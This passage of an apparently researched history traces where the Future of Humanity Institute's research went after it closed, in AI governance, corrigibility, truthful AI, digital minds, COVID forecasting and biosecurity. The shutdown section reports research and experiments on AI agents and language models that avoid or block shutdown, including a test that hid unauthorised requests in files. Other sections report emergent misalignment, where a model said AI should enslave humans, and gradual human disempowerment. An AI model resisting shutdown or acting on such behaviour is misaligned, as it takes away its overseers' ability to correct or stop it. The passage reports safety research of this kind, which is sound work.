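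GovAI still studies how to share the gains from AI, but its 2025 publications include no paper on the clause. None of the clause's six authors wrote GovAI's main paper that year on sharing benefits between countries. The proposal has mostly passed to people outside the group that wrote it, and no company is bound by it yet.

### AI governance at the Oxford Martin School

Some Oxford researchers still work on AI governance, including at the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding. Ord was a senior researcher at the School's AI Governance Initiative by early 2025, though it is unclear exactly when he joined. He also sits on the board of GovAI, which published his 2025 paper on how AI governance might change as companies use more computing power to run models.

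Other people connect the two organisations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists Robert Trager as co-director of the Initiative and GovAI's lead on international governance. Trager commented on Dafoe's agenda in 2018 and had joined GovAI's core team by the 2021 relaunch. The Initiative's *Autumn Newsletter* includes Janvi Ahuja, a doctoral student who models infectious diseases, and lists FHI among her affiliations.

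These links show that the Initiative shares people and a subject with FHI, but not that it grew out of FHI. Nobody seems to have published an account of FHI founding it or handing over a team or a research programme. By contrast, Sandberg writes that the School's programme on technology and employment continued the work of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who, in a project at FHI, developed their widely quoted estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Without similar evidence for the AI Governance Initiative, the safest description is that former FHI researchers joined it as individuals.

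## Technical AI safety and digital minds

GovAI kept its name, staff and funders when it left Oxford. FHI's technical AI safety researchers had less to take with them because each worked on a separate problem, often with collaborators elsewhere. They left one at a time for companies, nonprofits and other universities. Jan Leike, for example, went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough notes that every major language model now relies on it. Leike later headed alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

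### Armstrong and the off switch

An AI agent that earns rewards by completing tasks will usually earn less if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In a 2010 technical report, *Utility indifference*, Armstrong proposed that designers compensate the agent for whatever it would lose. If finishing the task is worth 10 points and shutdown is worth nothing, they add 10 points to shutdown, and the agent gains nothing by preventing it or bringing it about. In 2015 Armstrong and three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined the idea in *Corrigibility*, the paper that gave the wider problem its name. But they found that an indifferent agent has no reason to repair its off switch if it breaks, or to make sure that any new AI systems it builds will have one.

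A year later Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published a better-known result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which considers an agent that people occasionally interrupt while it is still learning. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

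Their solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is "safely interruptible" if it still learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again.

Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next, whatever the agent does next. A forced stop therefore doesn't bias the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. A small change to the rule fixes this.

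Orseau and Armstrong also showed how an agent that takes interruptions into account can end up avoiding them. In their example, rewards count half as much with each step into the future. The agent can stay in one place and collect 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move back and forth between that place and a second one, collecting 1 per step for a total of 2, but people can interrupt it in the second place. If they do so at least half the time, the second plan is worth less than 1.75, so the agent stays in the first place, where no one can interrupt it.

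The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Early on, people must sometimes let the agent carry on, or it won't explore enough to learn the task. The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Hudson (2025), points out the more basic limit that the description of the world has to leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. A capable AI system would probably know about both.

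The reassuring result for Q-learning also doesn't carry over to today's large language models, which developers train with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which Leike and Orseau wrote with colleagues at DeepMind, noted that these methods are not safely interruptible, though a modification sometimes makes them so. Researchers in Lausanne extended the 2016 proofs to groups of agents in 2017, but the work of 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to continue this mathematical research directly.

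### Armstrong's company

Armstrong had moved on to another problem by the time FHI closed. He and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI in Oxford, a benefit corporation that, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, launched in February 2022. It worked on "value extrapolation", the problem of how an AI system should apply a goal it learned in familiar conditions to new ones. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong said the founders believed that solving this was necessary and "almost sufficient" for making AI safe. They planned to sell the method first for limited systems, such as algorithms that become cautious and ask for guidance when their instructions are ambiguous, and to have it widely used before anyone built human-level AI.

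Readers of the announcement, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), were encouraging about the company but doubted the claim. One who knew Armstrong's earlier work asked what had changed, since people had disagreed for years about whether this kind of approach could succeed. Another asked how he would know he had solved the problem. Armstrong compared the problem to the moon landing, which NASA could not rehearse in full but could break down into parts it had tested or understood. He would want, for instance, an AI that could run a school from a list of moral principles, a strong theory of how the method behaves in extreme cases, and a record of failed attempts to break it. He admitted the list was not very novel.

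Aligned AI produced some evidence for its approach in 2023, using a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent may learn to run right instead of to collect the coin. Aligned AI's method kept both interpretations of the goal open, and when the researchers moved the coin, its agent got it more often. This is an example of value extrapolation, but human values are much more complex than a game with two plausible goals.

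By late 2025 much of the company's public work was about chatbots. Aligned AI (2025) was promoting a podcast by Gorman, its chief executive, on AI companionship and "chatbot psychosis". It was also promoting an AI chaperone, a language model that reads someone's conversation with a chatbot and flags signs of one-sided emotional attachment. Emma Rath, Armstrong and Gorman tested the chaperone on 30 artificial dialogues and reported that it caught every problem case without false alarms. The result is promising, but the test was very small. Papers by other researchers have begun to cite the work, including *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026). Armstrong is still working on AI safety, but the chaperone has little to do with his work at FHI.

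### The shutdown problem after FHI

Other people took up the problem of designing AI agents that can be switched off. Hudson, at the University of Toronto, imagines an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. It has to pass a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid blocks such requests. By default, the agent refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile to trigger a request.

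Hudson's method begins by letting the agent refuse any request without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. The designers reward each move by what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, even when the agent accepts. They add a small bonus for accepting and make the agent maximize only its immediate reward, so that it has no incentive to preserve its goal. The agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if a request comes. Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal that places no value on its own survival, with no loss of performance before a request arrives. The experiments are less conclusive because Hudson applied the method to language models only through prompts.

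A different proposal, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), puts an agent's aims in a strict order, so that no amount of success at its task can make up for resisting shutdown. It also includes a proof that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, which means an AI system could obey every request to stop and still cause harm between those requests.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether shutdown is so hard, and counts Orseau and Armstrong's paper among the formal results that suggest agents can be made to accept it. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires AI systems to resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a disaster, which is a stronger claim than supporters of that case have defended. Such a disaster would set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have reasons to stop.

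Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models. Thorstad concludes that one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes, and that a single model accounted for much of the problem.

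More recently, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. It inserted shutdown requests at ten points in each of 150 recorded coding tasks and sessions, and tested seven models with six versions of the request, for 63,000 trials in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned a "digitally signed message" as a possible off switch ten years earlier. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. The highest single failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

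Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on that benchmark rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. But models that complied readily were also easy to fool. When the researchers hid unauthorised requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. These results support Thorstad's point that clear requests matter, but clarity was not always enough. In the recorded sessions with real developers, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

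All this later work addresses the question FHI studied, and some of it cites FHI's papers. None of it continues an FHI project or has Armstrong as an author.

### Evans and truthful AI

In FHI's last years, Owain Evans worked mainly on getting AI systems to say true things. In 2021 he, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton created TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, because they were better at reproducing the mistakes in human writing.

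*Truthful AI*, a longer paper from the same year by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and others, proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. A ban on lying would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to know whether a system believes what it says. Some institutions would test systems before release, and others would judge disputed statements afterwards. Evans and his colleagues acknowledged that a political faction could take over the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship.

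Evans now leads a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, also called Truthful AI. It has directly continued some of the FHI work. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score almost 80% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, because the wrong answers had recognisable patterns. Evans, Lin and a colleague released a corrected version the same month.

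The group is better known for discovering odd side effects of training. In a 2025 study, Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training examples included a good reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

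Another 2025 study, which Evans co-wrote with researchers in a programme run by Anthropic, found that a model can pass on a preference to another model through data that seems unrelated. A model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a very similar base model.

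Evans first continued his FHI research as an individual, then built a new team around it. The early experiments tested whether models repeat human errors, while the later ones test what models learn in training without anyone intending it. The proposed institutions for judging truth have featured much less in the group's work.

### Drexler's services and his language for machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he questioned the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He argued that people build AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Each job has limits on time and resources, and a system can be superhuman at it without having any goals beyond it. Drexler argued that a large collection of such systems could do everything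 a superintelligent agent could.

Drexler applied this to AI research too. In his account, separate services would propose designs, run experiments and test the results, while people decided what to build. AI could then improve very quickly without the classic feared scenario, in which a single system repeatedly rewrites itself to become more intelligent. People could also compare the outputs of several systems and restrict the information each one had, which would make it harder for AI systems to deceive them.

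The main objection is that customers want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that an AI that can act for itself will beat one that only advises, because it does not have to wait for a human. Another objection is that services that call on one another could end up pursuing a goal no one chose. Sandberg writes that Drexler's report, written just before the rise of large language models, "prefigured many of the later developments". This is partly right, since companies do sell AI by the task and often run many copies of a model in separate sessions. But a few general models now do most of the jobs that Drexler gave to specialised systems, and developers are competing to make those models act with less supervision.

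Drexler has kept working on AI strategy since FHI closed and writes a newsletter called *AI Prospects*. His services model has influenced how others discuss AI, but it is the work of one author, and he left no team at FHI that could move elsewhere.

Drexler's last big FHI project was more technical. FHI's archive has two papers on it from 2021, a full report called *QNRs* (short for "quasilinguistic neural representations") and a shorter prospectus. Neural networks represent meanings as vectors, long lists of numbers that can express finer distinctions than words can. Drexler proposed a language for machines that would link these vectors in sentence-like structures. AI systems could use it to communicate and to build a shared store of knowledge that they could search, correct and extend, much as people do with written language.

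In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to reason by feeding its internal vectors back into itself instead of turning them into words. Their work shares Drexler's idea that words are a bottleneck for machines, but it did not continue his project or include a shared store of knowledge. Both approaches have the drawback that people cannot read vectors the way they can read a model's written reasoning.

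### Kulveit's group and the doctoral scholars

Jan Kulveit worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 and led its pandemic forecasting project. In 2022, he helped found the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague. The group studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact, a question that research on a single model can miss.

The group's best-known paper is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit wrote with Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and others. It describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over most of these roles, they have less incentive to do so. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and citizens with less political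 influence find it harder to regulate the companies. The argument depends on whether people could use the power they still have to stop the process early, and the paper offers few proven ways to do that.

Of these cases, Kulveit's group is the closest to a spin-out, because it existed before FHI closed and he could move to it. However, it was a new group with mostly new people, and it did not take over his FHI colleagues' research.

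The last doctoral scholars are harder to trace, with a few exceptions. Their degrees belonged to other Oxford departments, so the closure did not end their studies, and FHI does not seem to have published a list of their destinations like the one it made for the research scholars in 2020. Lewis Hammond, who joined FHI in 2019, became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. In 2025 he led a long report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) acknowledges comments from him and Hudson, and cites a paper by Armstrong on limiting AI's impact. Michael Cohen, another Oxford doctoral student at FHI, went to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 he co-authored Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world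 without pursuing goals in it.

### Digital minds

FHI was interested in digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that might have experiences, before it had a programme on them. In 2006 Bostrom asked whether running the same conscious computation twice would produce twice as much experience. He concluded that this depends on how the copies run, and that the amount could even be fractional. In 2021 he and Carl Shulman, an FHI researcher, considered "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. If such minds existed, a simple rule of maximising well-being could require people to give them almost everything.

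*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), also by Bostrom and Shulman, was an attempt to cover the whole subject in a long list of short claims, many of them tentative, about consciousness, moral status, security, politics and what to do now. One problem it raises is that software can copy itself. If every digital mind had a vote, someone could win an election by making more of them, and a guaranteed income for each would soon become unaffordable. It also suggests inexpensive precautions for existing systems. For example, developers could store old AI models instead of deleting them, so that people could make amends later if it turned out the models had been mistreated.

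In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. The promise closely matches the suggestion, and Anthropic gave the possible welfare of models as one reason. But it also cited safety, users' attachment to old models and the models' value for research, so the match does not show that Anthropic got the idea from FHI.

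### The consciousness indicators

The digital minds programme's most influential work was *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (August 2023), a report by Patrick Butlin of FHI, Robert Long and 17 others, including neuroscientists and AI researchers. It came out in FHI's last year. By then Long, who had led the programme, was at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco.

The report offers a way to assess an AI system by its design rather than by what it says. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Butlin and Long took several scientific theories of consciousness and worked out what each one implies about how a conscious system must work. From these they derived 14 "indicator properties", which they looked for in the design of AI systems.

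| Theory or condition | Indicators | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | 2 | Information loops back through the system and forms an organised picture of a scene |
| Global workspace | 4 | Specialised parts compete for a limited space whose contents are available to all of them |
| Higher-order theories | 4 | The system monitors which of its own perceptions are reliable |
| Attention schema | 1 | The system has a model of its own attention and uses it for control |
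| Predictive processing | 1 | The system predicts its inputs and learns from the errors |
| Agency and embodiment | 2 | The system learns to pursue goals and models how its actions affect what it perceives |

The more indicators a system has, the stronger a candidate it is for consciousness. No system the report examined was a strong candidate. Language models of the time, for instance, had no clear equivalent of a limited workspace. But the report found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators.

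The whole method depends on the explicit assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued at length against this. He thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, for example on the way a body constantly regulates itself to survive. If he is right, an AI system could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing. Some indicators are also loosely defined, so a very simple program might technically satisfy a few of them.

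Long and Butlin now work together again at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems. Long helped to found it and became its executive director, and Butlin went to the Global Priorities Institute before joining. Kyle Fish, another founder, left in 2024 to work on model welfare at Anthropic. In 2025, before Claude Opus 4 was released, Eleos interviewed it about its welfare and warned that the model's answers were not reliable evidence of what it was really like. Eleos is the clearest direct continuation of this part of FHI's work, although it is a new organisation and inherited nothing from Oxford.

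Butlin, Long and most of their co-authors published a shorter version of the method in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, with the philosophers David Chalmers and Tim Bayne as new contributors. The shorter version still derives indicators from theories, and treats them as evidence that should raise or lower confidence rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with no formal link to FHI, extended this approach in its *Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). The model combines many more indicators with a wider range of views about consciousness, and calculates how much the evidence should change the probability that a system is conscious. Its first results counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. The model makes disagreements easier to see, because readers can give more weight to the theories they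 find plausible. The answer still depends heavily on which theory is true, which the model cannot settle.

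## Biosecurity and epidemic forecasting

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, Kulveit stopped working on AI for a year to forecast the pandemic. He set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project (EpiFor) with colleagues from FHI and friends from the Czech effective altruism community. A few months later it became the clearest documented case of FHI work that did not go ahead despite having a plan, a team and an offer of money.

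### The forecasting service

In *What we tried*, his history of the project, Kulveit says he expected official modellers to keep their raw results private and advise prestigious clients such as the American and British governments, leaving most developing countries short of forecasts. He also expected many of them to use the number of confirmed cases, although the number of people infected was often ten or even a hundred times higher. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act before he started EpiFor himself.

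The team asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to estimate infections in a few countries. It used simple mathematical models to extend those estimates to other countries, then fed the results into a large epidemic model. A public dashboard showed what might happen in most countries under a weak or strong government response. The site reached 10,000 daily users, according to Sandberg, but never became popular in the English-speaking world.

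Governments and charities soon asked for more help than EpiFor could give. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined the modelling group of Africa's public health agency, but turned down the health ministry of a country with more than 100 million people. It also advised a vaccine manufacturer on where to hold trials. A vaccine trial finishes only when enough participants have caught the disease, so the company needed to know months ahead where infections would be common. Kulveit thinks this advice made little difference because COVID was widespread in most places.

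### The extension that never happened

By June 2020 Kulveit wanted to forecast the second wave. In *How we failed*, which he wrote with Gavin Leech, he says the team had good estimates of how much government measures and the seasons affected transmission, forecasters who could predict when governments would impose new measures, and developers who could combine these in one model. He thought the model could give about three months' warning. Ough describes the plan as worldwide, while Kulveit claims only that the forecast would probably have been the best of its kind for Western countries.

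A large funder from outside the effective altruism movement offered about $100,000. Oxford had difficulty accepting it, which Ough attributes partly to the team's plan to hire outside software engineers. Kulveit says the university could not take the money in a way that let him contract superforecasters in time. He also says, though Ough does not mention it, that the team tried to receive the grant through a charity. The funder replied that it could support only charities it had vetted, and that vetting would take too long and cost too much for such a small donation. No effective altruist funder provided the money either.

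Oxford's rules blocked the grant first, but they were not the only obstacle. The grant was also tiny compared with the £13.3 million Open Philanthropy granted FHI in 2018. By Ough's dating, the hiring freeze began months later, so FHI's normal administrative limits were enough to stop the project.

The loss to the world is harder to judge. Kulveit acknowledges his conflict of interest, and the model was never built, so nobody can test its accuracy. He wanted forecasters as well as equations because forecasts three months ahead depend heavily on what governments and the public will do. Even an accurate warning would have helped only if governments had acted on it.

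### What survives of the code, data and site

EpiFor has ended, but much of its code is still public. A GitHub account called epidemics has nine repositories, including the code for the dashboard, a library for processing forecasts, and the data and code for a study of government measures. A documentation site, COVIDNPIs, has installation instructions for the study's model and a short example. The model needs PyMC3, a statistics library that its developers have since replaced, so running it will probably require installing old software first.

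Some of the other copies are of limited use. An earlier repository, *covid 19 npis*, has data from a superseded draft and a notice directing readers to the newer repository. Imperial College London's catalogue has an entry for the November 2020 version of the code, *epidemics/COVIDNPIs*, but no files.

Sandberg links to a Wayback Machine copy of the dashboard from 30 April 2020. Archived copies of interactive pages often lack the data that the pages loaded separately. It is unclear whether anyone kept a full set of EpiFor's forecasts, without which nobody can check how accurate they were.

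Kulveit's team chose to drop one part of the project, a database of government measures that dozens of volunteers had helped build. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, five minutes' walk from FHI, had released a similar database with the help of 100 volunteers, and the team assumed it would be better. Kulveit later doubted the decision because some of the school's design choices made its data very hard to use for estimating each measure's effect.

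The work on seasons continued. *Seasonal variation in SARS-CoV-2 transmission in temperate climates* (2022) estimated that the virus spread about 42% less easily in midsummer than in midwinter. But most of the people who could have combined such results into a forecasting service moved to other work. Kulveit returned to AI, as did two of the study's lead researchers, Sören Mindermann and Mrinank Sharma.

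### Which government measures reduced transmission

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) grew out of EpiFor's need for better inputs. The study used data from 41 countries for January to May 2020. *Science* published it online that December and in print in 2021.

Their model used reported cases and deaths to estimate how many people caught the virus each day. It then compared changes in transmission with the dates on which each government introduced its measures. The researchers could learn little from a single country, because most governments introduced several measures within days of each other. But countries chose different combinations in different orders, so analysing many countries together allowed the researchers to partly separate the effects of each measure.

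| Measure | Estimated reduction in transmission | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Limiting gatherings to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Limiting gatherings to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing some high-risk businesses | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Closing most nonessential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
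| Adding a stay-at-home order | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The percentages apply to the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The study estimated this at about 3.3 without any measures. Limiting gatherings to 10 people would cut it to 1.9, closing schools and universities as well would bring it to about 1.2, and closing most nonessential businesses too would bring it to just under 0.9. An epidemic shrinks once the number is below 1, so by these estimates a typical country could have controlled the first wave without ordering people to stay at home.

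The study's main advance was to separate the effects of individual measures. In an influential report in March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London had estimated the measures' combined effect because they had too little data to separate them. Kulveit thinks the report's use of "lockdown" for the whole package encouraged people to see the choice as lockdown or nothing.

The ranges in the table are wide, and later work suggests they may still be too narrow. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* (2021) applied a similar model to Brauner's data and found generally smaller effects, though in nearly the same order. The ranking of the measures therefore seems more reliable than the percentages.

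The results also depend on assumptions about the disease. *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (2025) found that all measures together cut transmission by about 50% in the first wave, compared with about 80% in some earlier studies. (Multiplying Brauner's estimates together gives 77%.) The Dutch researchers attribute the gap to their assumption of four days between one infection and the next, when others had assumed five to seven. With a shorter interval, the same growth in cases implies that each person infects fewer others, so the measures had less transmission to prevent.

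A more general objection is that people also became more careful on their own, often in the same week that their government acted, so a model based on dates can easily attribute the whole change to the law. According to *Using a Bayesian hierarchical approach to study the association between non-pharmaceutical interventions*, a German study that used similar methods, the reviewers behind one large meta-analysis excluded mathematical models because they doubted the models' assumptions.

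Members of the same group updated the estimates. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 measures in Europe's second wave. Closures and limits on gatherings still worked, but less well than in the first wave, and the drop was especially clear for schools. By then schools and businesses had safety rules and people kept their distance, so closures prevented fewer infections.

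The *Science* paper also lost a section that the team considered important. They had surveyed people about how much they would dislike each measure, such as two weeks without bars or two months of compulsory masks, so that governments could weigh a measure's burden against its benefit. Reviewers objected to the survey and its methods, and the team eventually cut the whole analysis. It remains in the first version of the preprint, and the title in the old GitHub repository still includes "perceived burden". Kulveit said that a much less prominent journal would probably have taken the full version, but that far fewer people would have read it.

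Sandberg calls the study one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the history of *Science*. Kulveit says, more narrowly, that it was among the ten most discussed by its Altmetric score, which mostly counts mentions in news and on social media. Sandberg also lists it among the biosecurity team's contributions, but its 19 authors included people from Oxford's computer science, statistics and engineering departments and from other universities.

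### Managing hazardous information

FHI's biosecurity team spent more of its time on future threats. One of its main subjects was information hazards, Bostrom's term for true information that could cause harm if it spread. A scientist who publishes a weakness in society's defences may help others fix it, but may also give an attacker an idea. Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and a colleague examined this problem in a 2019 paper on biotechnology.

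The problem is worse when many people can each decide to publish. Suppose ten laboratories make the same discovery and nine judge it too dangerous to release. The tenth can publish anyway, so the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. FHI researchers called this the "unilateralist's curse", and the institute's archive has a 2012 technical report on it by Armstrong. The biosecurity team later suggested "no-undercut" rules for funders and journals, presumably meaning that none would accept a project another had turned down as too dangerous.

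In 2020, Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson examined whether a biological attack is more likely to come from one of many people with few resources or one of a few powerful organisations. They modelled an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. With ten steps, a group that has a 90% chance of success at each step completes 35% of its attempts, while a group that has a 50% chance completes 0.1%. With two steps, the figures are 81% and 25%. Sandberg and Nelson concluded that powerful groups are the more likely source while an attack is complicated, but that weaker ones could become the more likely source, because there are many more of them, if technology removes enough steps.

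A team with these concerns had reasons to leave some of its work unpublished. Gaps in its public record may reflect caution, so a missing paper is weaker evidence that work stopped than it would be in most fields.

### The plan for a national institute

The team's most specific proposal to the British government was for a new institution. In evidence to Parliament, Nelson (2019) and her colleagues recommended a National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety. After the pandemic began, Nelson and Lewis (2020) developed the idea in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*. They argued that the country should also prepare for accidents and deliberate attacks, which could be even worse than another natural outbreak.

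The proposed institute would work alongside government on four priorities: preventing biological weapons, developing faster defences, making biotechnology safer around the world, and training specialists. The proposal is three pages long and includes no budget. It is labelled "Biosecurity Working Paper 1" on the cover, but the archive has no second paper in that series.

FHI's staff made the same case elsewhere. In written evidence, Lewis noted that the national risk register had suggested a new infectious disease might cause up to 100 deaths, and recommended better use of forecasting. *IR Call for Evidence*, a submission to the government's review of security and foreign policy, again proposed the institute. It also proposed a Biosecurity Leadership Council to connect scientists with security officials.

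In December 2020 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both houses of Parliament, made a similar recommendation. *Biosecurity and national security*, its report, called for a national centre with expertise on "the full spectrum" of biological risks. The committee cited Nelson's 2019 evidence on the misuse of research, but not in support of the centre. Its plan gave more attention to natural disease and less to weapons than FHI's did.

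The government did not agree to create the centre. In its reply, which the committee published as *Biosecurity and national security* (2021), it pointed to its new Institute for Health Protection and said it was still working out who should be responsible for biosecurity in the long term. This did not meet the concern of the committee, which already knew about the institute and had warned that a key part of it would not necessarily have expertise beyond public health.

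Several of the proposal's aims later became policy. Nelson had told the UK Parliament that, as far as she knew, no minister yet had the oversight of dual-use research (research that people could also use to cause harm) that the 2018 strategy had mentioned. In June 2023 the government published a new *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which promised a dedicated minister, regular exercises and a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor dangers as they appeared. It also included a Biosecurity Leadership Council, a name the earlier submission had used. But the Tony Blair Institute, in *A New National Purpose*, judged the first year of work on the strategy slower than expected.

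By June 2025 ministers had promised money for a "new network of national biosecurity centres", according to a question in Hansard's *National Security Strategy Debate* (2025). The name is close to the one FHI proposed, but the centres are mainly laboratories, including the animal disease site at Weybridge. Nelson and Lewis had wanted a small body of experts to set priorities across government, and Britain still has no single institution with that job. Other groups were asking for many of the same reforms, so it is hard to know how much of the 2023 strategy came from FHI.

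### Where the team went

Snyder-Beattie had been FHI's director of research and had represented it at a United Nations meeting on biological weapons in 2017. He left for Open Philanthropy in 2019, before the freeze, and came to lead its grantmaking on biosecurity. There he could fund far more work than FHI's team could have done itself.

Nelson went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that had published *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on extreme risks by Ord, Nelson, Lewis, Millett and others. Her job there is the closest continuation of FHI's policy work in Britain. Millett became head of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which develops safeguards for biotechnology, and kept an Oxford affiliation. After leaving FHI, Nelson and Millett worked with Rose and other colleagues on a *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security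 Strategy (BSS)*, which welcomed the strategy's plans for clearer leadership.

Lewis is the hardest of the four to trace. He wrote or co-wrote much of the team's best-known work, but Sandberg does not say where he went, and no later post is clearly documented. Sandberg also mentions several junior researchers who took temporary government posts advising on technology, but he does not name them or say whether they stayed.

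## Macrostrategy and the book Grand Futures

FHI's biosecurity researchers found new jobs partly because governments and funders wanted advice on pandemics. Demand is much lower for macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. Much of it is a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would radically change which course of action looks best. Sandberg compares finding one to realising you have been holding the map upside down. Researchers cannot promise to find one before a grant runs out, and no academic discipline trains people to look for them.

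Before the closure, Bostrom wrote on his website that FHI had more or less served its purpose, because work like FHI's now had much broader support. Support has plainly broadened for AI safety, but less so for macrostrategy.

### The astronomical waste argument

Bostrom published the standard example of a crucial consideration in 2003, two years before he founded FHI. His paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with what is lost by delaying space settlement, since the stars are burning fuel that a spacefaring civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom assumed that the local supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would seem to have a duty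 to develop technology as fast as possible.

The risk of extinction reverses this conclusion. Suppose the future could last a billion years and would be about equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save the same amount on average, because extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that such a cut was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Realistic delays last years or decades, so a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed.

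Ough cites the paper to explain why FHI staff might have seen Oxford's slowness as a profound wrong. But by the paper's reasoning, slowness matters very little unless it makes a catastrophe more likely.

In *The Precipice*, Ord later estimated how much would be lost through delay. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, and he put the loss at about one part in five billion per year. At that rate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 50 million years.

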